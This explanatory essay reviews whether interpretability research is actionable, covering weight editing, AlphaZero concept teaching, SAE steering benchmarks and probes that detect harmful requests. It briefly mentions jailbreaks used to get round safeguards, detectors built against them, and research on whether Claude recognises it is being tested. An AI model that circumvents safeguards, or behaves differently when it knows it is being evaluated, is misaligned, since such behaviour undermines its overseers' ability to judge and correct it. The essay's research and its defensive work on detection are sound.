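Google DeepMind's interpretability team now judges its work by whether it helps with some other task. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) propose a similar standard for the whole field in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*. They call a piece of interpretability work actionable if it produces insights that guide actions towards a goal outside interpretability. They define an action as a decision that someone would not otherwise have made. Even an accurate circuit doesn't count if an engineer would have made the same decision without it.

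Work that acts on an explanation can be graded on concreteness, which is how precisely it specifies the action, and validation, which is how well someone has tested whether the action helps. Suppose a researcher finds a neuron that contributes to a model inventing references. "Developers could use this to reduce false citations" is vague and untested. "Halve the output of this neuron" is concrete but untested. To validate it, someone has to halve the output, count the invented references before and after, and check that the model hasn't got worse at other things. They should also try simply telling the model to cite only documents it has been given.

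Orgad and colleagues complain that researchers often skip this last comparison and test interpretability methods only against each other. Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of the submitted papers were flagged by at least one reviewer as insufficiently actionable. But Orgad and colleagues don't expect all research to be useful immediately. An early study of how MLPs store facts didn't recommend any action, but later methods for editing those facts built on it.

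### One finding, three readers

Suppose a hospital uses a model to predict which patients will need intensive care, and researchers suspect that it relies too heavily on patients' recorded ethnicity. Orgad and colleagues cite 2025 work by Ahsan and others that looked for this kind of reliance in clinical predictions by swapping internal activations. Different people could act on the finding, but they would need it in different forms:

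| Reader | Decision | What the explanation should contain | How to test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Whether to change the model or its training data | The parts that carry ethnicity, and what happens when someone removes them | Compare the repaired model with one retrained on better data |
| Clinician | Whether to trust a prediction about one patient | The clinical signs behind the prediction, and a warning if ethnicity changed it | See whether doctors make better decisions with the explanation |
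| Regulator | Whether the hospital may use the model | How often ethnicity changes predictions, for which groups, and what nobody has tested | See whether another auditor gets the same result at a reasonable cost |

Faithfulness and usability need separate tests, because a doctor with a minute to spare could find a perfectly faithful wiring diagram useless, and a short explanation in medical terms could be easy to use but false. The usability test has to involve people. Orgad and colleagues point to earlier evidence that explanations don't reliably improve people's performance. A doctor also has good reason to ignore an explanation that changes when someone rewords the patient's notes.

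The regulator's question is the hardest to answer because it is partly about whether something is absent from the model. If a developer removes one route by which ethnicity affects predictions, another may remain. Orgad and colleagues describe verifying that a dangerous mechanism is absent as a largely unsolved problem, even for models whose weights are public. An outside auditor may not have access to the weights.

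### Changing a model by hand

Bushnaq and colleagues used the rank-one pieces from VPD to edit their 67-million-parameter language model. They wanted it to complete every emoticon as a surprised face, with "o" after ":" instead of ")" or "-(". Putting "o" after every colon would ruin ordinary text, so the edit had to work only where the model was already treating the colon as the start of an emoticon.

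In one MLP matrix, they found six pieces that activate on the first character of an emoticon and hardly at all elsewhere. They chose one of them to edit. They left its input vector *V* alone, so the piece still responded to the same thing, and replaced its output vector *U* with

new *U* = −α × *u* / ‖*u*‖

where *u* is the direction that raises the score of the token "o", and α sets the strength of the edit. The minus sign is needed because this piece's dot product with *V* is negative on emoticons. If the dot product is −2 and α is 3, the piece adds 6 units in the direction of "o".

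The edit made "o" much more likely in the right places. Bushnaq and colleagues then measured its side effects as the KL divergence between the edited and original models. They measured this over the 20 tokens on either side of an emoticon, and separately over all the text where the piece didn't matter. For comparison, they trained low-rank adapters on the same matrix to produce "o" while changing as little else as possible.

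| Examples used to train the adapter | Better trade-off near emoticons | Better trade-off across the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Adapter | Hand edit |
| 947 | Adapter | Adapter |

An engineer with 947 examples should therefore train the adapter, since the hand edit has an advantage only when examples are scarce. The comparison is complicated, though, because the adapters also benefited from VPD's explanation. Their training examples came from places where VPD had marked the chosen piece as important. The researchers also measured success only where that piece was active, so the result doesn't show how the edited model handles emoticons that depend mostly on the other five pieces.

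Bushnaq and colleagues say that "the example is cherry picked", because the model had a few pieces devoted to emoticons. They also used the first editing technique they tried, and a better one might cause fewer side effects. The experiment is good evidence that someone can change a model's behavior by editing a piece of its weights, but weak evidence that this is a good way to fix a model, partly because the edit met no practical need.

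GPT-6 Astra's edit to Qwen3.5-0.8B, a model about 12 times larger, repaired a fault by making the model much less likely to get stuck repeating itself on mathematics problems. The obvious alternative is a repetition penalty, a common setting that makes a model less likely to reuse recent words. If that setting raised the mathematics score by a similar amount, a user wouldn't need to know anything about the weights.

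Some repairs need much less explanation. Orgad and colleagues cite 2025 work by Agia and others on robots that learn from demonstrations. The researchers found harmful demonstrations using influence functions, which estimate how much each training example helped or hurt the trained model. They got state-of-the-art results with only 33% of the original data. They didn't need to explain the network's internal steps to decide which demonstrations to drop.

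### Teaching chess champions

An explanation can also change what people do. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, is stronger than any human player. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched its network for ideas that strong players might not know, then tried to teach them those ideas.

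AlphaZero combines a network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search through possible continuations. The search gives a preferred line of play and several worse ones. Schut and colleagues looked for a direction *v* in the network's activations that separates them:

*v* · (activations in the preferred line) ≥ *v* · (activations in a worse line)

at every step. They chose the *v* with the smallest total of absolute entries, which favours directions that use few units. For example, suppose the activations are (3, 1, 2) in the preferred line and (1, 1, 4) in a worse one. The direction (1, 0, 0) gives 3 and 1, so it separates the lines using one unit. Real lines have many steps, and each adds a condition that *v* has to meet. The researchers treated each direction as a candidate concept, meaning some idea that might motivate the whole plan.

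This gives far too many candidates, and many are trivial or already known. The researchers began with positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, since those are more likely to involve something it learned late in training. They then applied two filters:

1. **Can another player learn it?** For each concept, they collected positions that fit it and took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of them. They trained this student on some of the positions and tested it on others. The filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.
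2. **Is it new to people?** They tried to rebuild each direction from patterns in AlphaZero's games, then from patterns in grandmasters' games. They kept it only if AlphaZero's patterns always gave the smaller error. This removed 27.1% of what was left.

Out of 1,000 candidates, about 17 would survive both filters. The novelty test is rather indirect, because showing that a concept fits AlphaZero's games better than human games doesn't prove that no player has thought of it.

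Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, each tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions, then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. The explanation consisted entirely of examples, with no name or description for any concept. Chess players often learn this way.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it elsewhere, which provoked a pawn move, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn move weakened the opponent's king enough for AlphaZero to sacrifice its queen later in the line. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before studying the solutions, and solved two of four new ones afterwards.

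| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four players improved. They did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12, which seems too small. If the 13 concepts count as independent observations, gains and losses like these imply a standard error of at least 0.3. The improvement would still be hard to explain by chance alone, but its size is quite uncertain.

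A bigger problem is that the study had no control group. The players may have improved because they learned the concepts, or because they learned from the first round that the obvious move was usually wrong. Schut and colleagues raise the second possibility, though they think players at this level already look for unusual moves. A control group could have studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions before taking the same final test. The researchers did run this comparison on the AI students, which were early versions of AlphaZero, and the ones that studied random positions improved much less. That supports the claim that the concepts can be taught, but the result may not apply to grandmasters.

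The same control would also show whether the interpretability work was necessary. Grandmasters already study engine games. If they learned just as much from a random selection of AlphaZero's surprising moves, nobody would need to look inside the network to choose what to teach them.

### Clues for scientists

Scientists can use a trained network in much the same way, to find a pattern they hadn't noticed in their data. One example is the formula for the density of dark matter that Cranmer and colleagues extracted from a network.

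This use requires less of an explanation in one respect, because a scientist can use a pattern that holds in the world even if it misdescribes how the network works. But the pattern also has to hold in new data, which is a demanding requirement in medicine, where a network has thousands of features and a dataset contains many accidental differences.

Suppose a researcher tests 10,000 features for a link to a disease, using the usual 5% threshold, and none of them is linked to it. About 500 will pass by chance. If the researcher tests those 500 on new patients with the same threshold, about 25 will pass again. A threshold of 0.01% in the second test would reduce the expected number of false findings to 0.05.

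New patients from the same hospital may not be independent enough. If the sickest patients were all scanned on one machine, a feature that detects that machine will look like a sign of disease in the new patients too. The researcher needs patients from another hospital, and should also check whether ordinary statistics on age, blood tests and other recorded measurements would have found the same link.

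In the 2026 paper *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues argue that SAEs are most useful for discovery, and they outline uses in the health and social sciences. They suggest that this reconciles the method's successes with its disappointing results, most of which came from tasks where researchers already knew which concept they wanted.

### Steering against prompting

One such task is steering, which means making a model's answers express a chosen concept. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared about a dozen methods on 500 concepts in two Gemma models, with 2 and 9 billion weights. It also tested whether the methods could detect those concepts in text.

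The simplest method that uses activations takes the difference between two averages:

*w* = average activations on text with the concept − average activations on text without it

The dot product of *w* with the activations on new text can be used to detect the concept. Adding a multiple of *w* to the model's activations as it generates text steers the model. Wu and colleagues had a language model produce 144 labelled examples per concept, half of which contained the concept.

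For steering, another language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points on each of three criteria, which were expressing the concept, following the user's instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three. Points of 2, 2 and 1 give 3 / (½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5, and a zero on any criterion makes the overall score zero. A method therefore scores poorly if it introduces the concept but ruins the answer. The detection score is the chance that a passage with the concept gets a higher reading than one without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

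| Method | Detection | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Low-rank adapter | not tested | 0.615 |
| One direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen using the labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting steered the model better than every method that changes activations. The SAE features did poorly even though the concepts came from the SAEs' published labels, so each concept was supposed to have its own feature. Using the labelled examples to choose features made them much better at detecting concepts but no better at steering. The linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the activations, was one of the best detectors but one of the worst ways to steer. A direction that reveals a concept may have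 little effect on what the model writes, so anyone planning to intervene has to test the intervention itself.

Wu and colleagues blame some of the SAEs' poor results on the labels, which tended to describe particular words rather than broader ideas. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tested this explanation. They used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag posts with topics such as "baseball". For each SAE feature, they measured the share of each post's tokens that activated it and found the tag this share predicted best. They dropped rare tags, as well as features that seemed to have little effect on the output, and then kept the 50 best matches for each site.

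Features chosen this way steered Gemma 2 9B far better, about as well as the low-rank adapters in AxBench but not as well as prompting. So better labels seem to help. However, Jørgensen and Hansen looked for features that matched some tag well, whereas a user usually starts with a concept and needs a feature for it. Their tags also seem to have been easier, because prompting scored higher on them too. They took the adapters' score from the original study without retraining adapters on the new tags, so the scores for features and adapters aren't directly comparable.

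On the concept score alone, the gap between steering and prompting nearly closed, so most of the remaining difference must come from less fluent or less relevant answers. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as "controlled damage" and don't recommend it for products. They see it mainly as a way to check a feature's label. If amplifying a "baseball" feature makes the model write about baseball, the label is probably right.

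### Detecting harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported on a task closer to a real safety problem. They wanted to detect when a user intends harm, including when the request contains a jailbreak (text designed to get round a model's safeguards). They trained detectors on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on about 3,850 that involved new datasets and new jailbreaks. Some prompts only looked harmful, such as those that quoted a dangerous request and asked how many words it contained.

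They had expected SAEs to do well here. A detector that uses a few meaningful features should be less likely to latch on to accidents of the training data. Instead:

- An ordinary linear probe on the activations was almost perfect, even on the new kinds of prompt.
- A detector using one SAE feature couldn't even fit the training data.
- A detector using about 20 features did well on familiar kinds of prompt but clearly worse on new ones.
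- Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

A linear probe also did worse when given the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations, because the SAE had lost some information the task needed.

The features did help Smith and colleagues notice that the harmful and harmless prompts in the training data differed in irrelevant formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. The team fixed this before the main comparison, but they think they could have found the problem without SAEs, given more time. *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, a post about the comparison on 113 classification tasks, similarly reports that promising results for SAEs kept disappearing once the researchers had worked hard enough on a simpler method.

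DeepMind's team decided to give basic SAE research a lower priority, citing the harmful-intent result, other groups' failures with steering and with removing knowledge from models, and the shortage of convincing successes. By December 2025, they had extended this argument to complete reverse engineering. One of Nanda's examples is Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet recognises that it is being tested, where simple steering worked better than more complex methods.

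### What the critics of these tests say

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, replied that the harmful-intent experiment doesn't test the quality of SAEs. Even a perfect SAE might not produce a better detector, because a classifier that relies on a few clear concepts may not generalise better than one that uses everything. He thinks some of the negative results should lower people's expectations of interpretability as a whole, since they show that ordinary methods can do more than researchers had assumed.

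A commenter in the same discussion suggested that the model may have its own concept that nearly matches "harmful intent" as the researchers define it. A linear probe learns the researchers' version because they supply the labels. An SAE might find the model's version, which would be worse for this test but better for predicting what the model will do. The commenter proposed checking this by predicting the model's own behaviour, such as whether it will refuse a request. That would be a fairer test of an explanation, though it wouldn't help a company that needs to block requests it defines as harmful.

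Marks thinks interpretability has the best chance where nobody can collect data that separates the behaviour they want from the one they don't. Suppose a classifier learns to predict people's jobs from biographies in which all the nurses are women and all the professors are men. No example shows whether the classifier is using gender or work. Marks and his colleagues removed features they recognised as being about gender, without needing examples of male nurses. But other researchers later found that deleting gendered words from the text also worked well on this task. Marks accepts that the task was easier than he had thought, but still thinks the approach could matter for problems with no such shortcut. Another commenter doubted that such problems would come up often, since anyone willing to put in the effort interpretability takes could use it to make better data instead.

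SAEs are also limited as tools for discovering the unknown, the use Peng and colleagues defend. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested four SAE designs on artificial data whose true features they knew. Three recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, even though they explained about 71% of the variance. Real activations may be easier or harder to decompose. But if an SAE can miss this much, finding no suspicious features is hardly any reassurance, though any that do appear are worth following up.

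### Choosing how much to explain

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from DeepMind's team, recommends starting with prompting, steering, probing and reading the model's written reasoning, and designing something more complex only if these fail. This is a good default because a new prompt takes minutes to test, whereas working out a circuit took a researcher about a day, even in a model built to be readable.

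Someone who wants a model to behave differently, and can say how, should try a prompt first. If the change has to hold without a prompt and they have a few hundred good examples, they can try fine-tuning next. A determined user can defeat both with jailbreaks. For detecting something they can already label, a linear probe takes little compute and is hard to outperform. They should test the probe on kinds of input that weren't in the training data, as Smith and colleagues did.

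A partial explanation makes sense when the engineer can't say what is wrong. A model might fail for one group of customers for no obvious reason. Features or written descriptions of activations could suggest a cause, and the engineer can stop as soon as the suggestion is specific enough to test. It's worth also asking a language model to suggest causes from the same transcripts. In an auditing exercise that Marks describes, searching the training data by meaning was a strong competitor to SAEs. A partial explanation is also reasonable when the engineer knows which cue a model shouldn't use but has no data that lacks that cue.

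Ordinary testing finds more failures than people sometimes assume, but an explanation can suggest further inputs to test. Anyone who tried lists of increasing length would have discovered that the model closes long nested lists wrongly. Few testers would have thought to put an unmatched bracket in a comment before a short list, but the engineer could get the idea for that test from the bracket-counting circuit.

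A full explanation is worth the effort only when the network is small enough to understand, there are too many possible inputs to test, and a rare failure would have serious consequences. A small network that controls a valve from continuous sensor readings might qualify. The network that finds the largest of four numbers doesn't, because a computer can check every input. No one can come close to explaining a large language model completely, so a regulator shouldn't approve one on the grounds that researchers looked inside and found no dangerous mechanism. It would be safer to restrict what the model can do and keep testing it in use.
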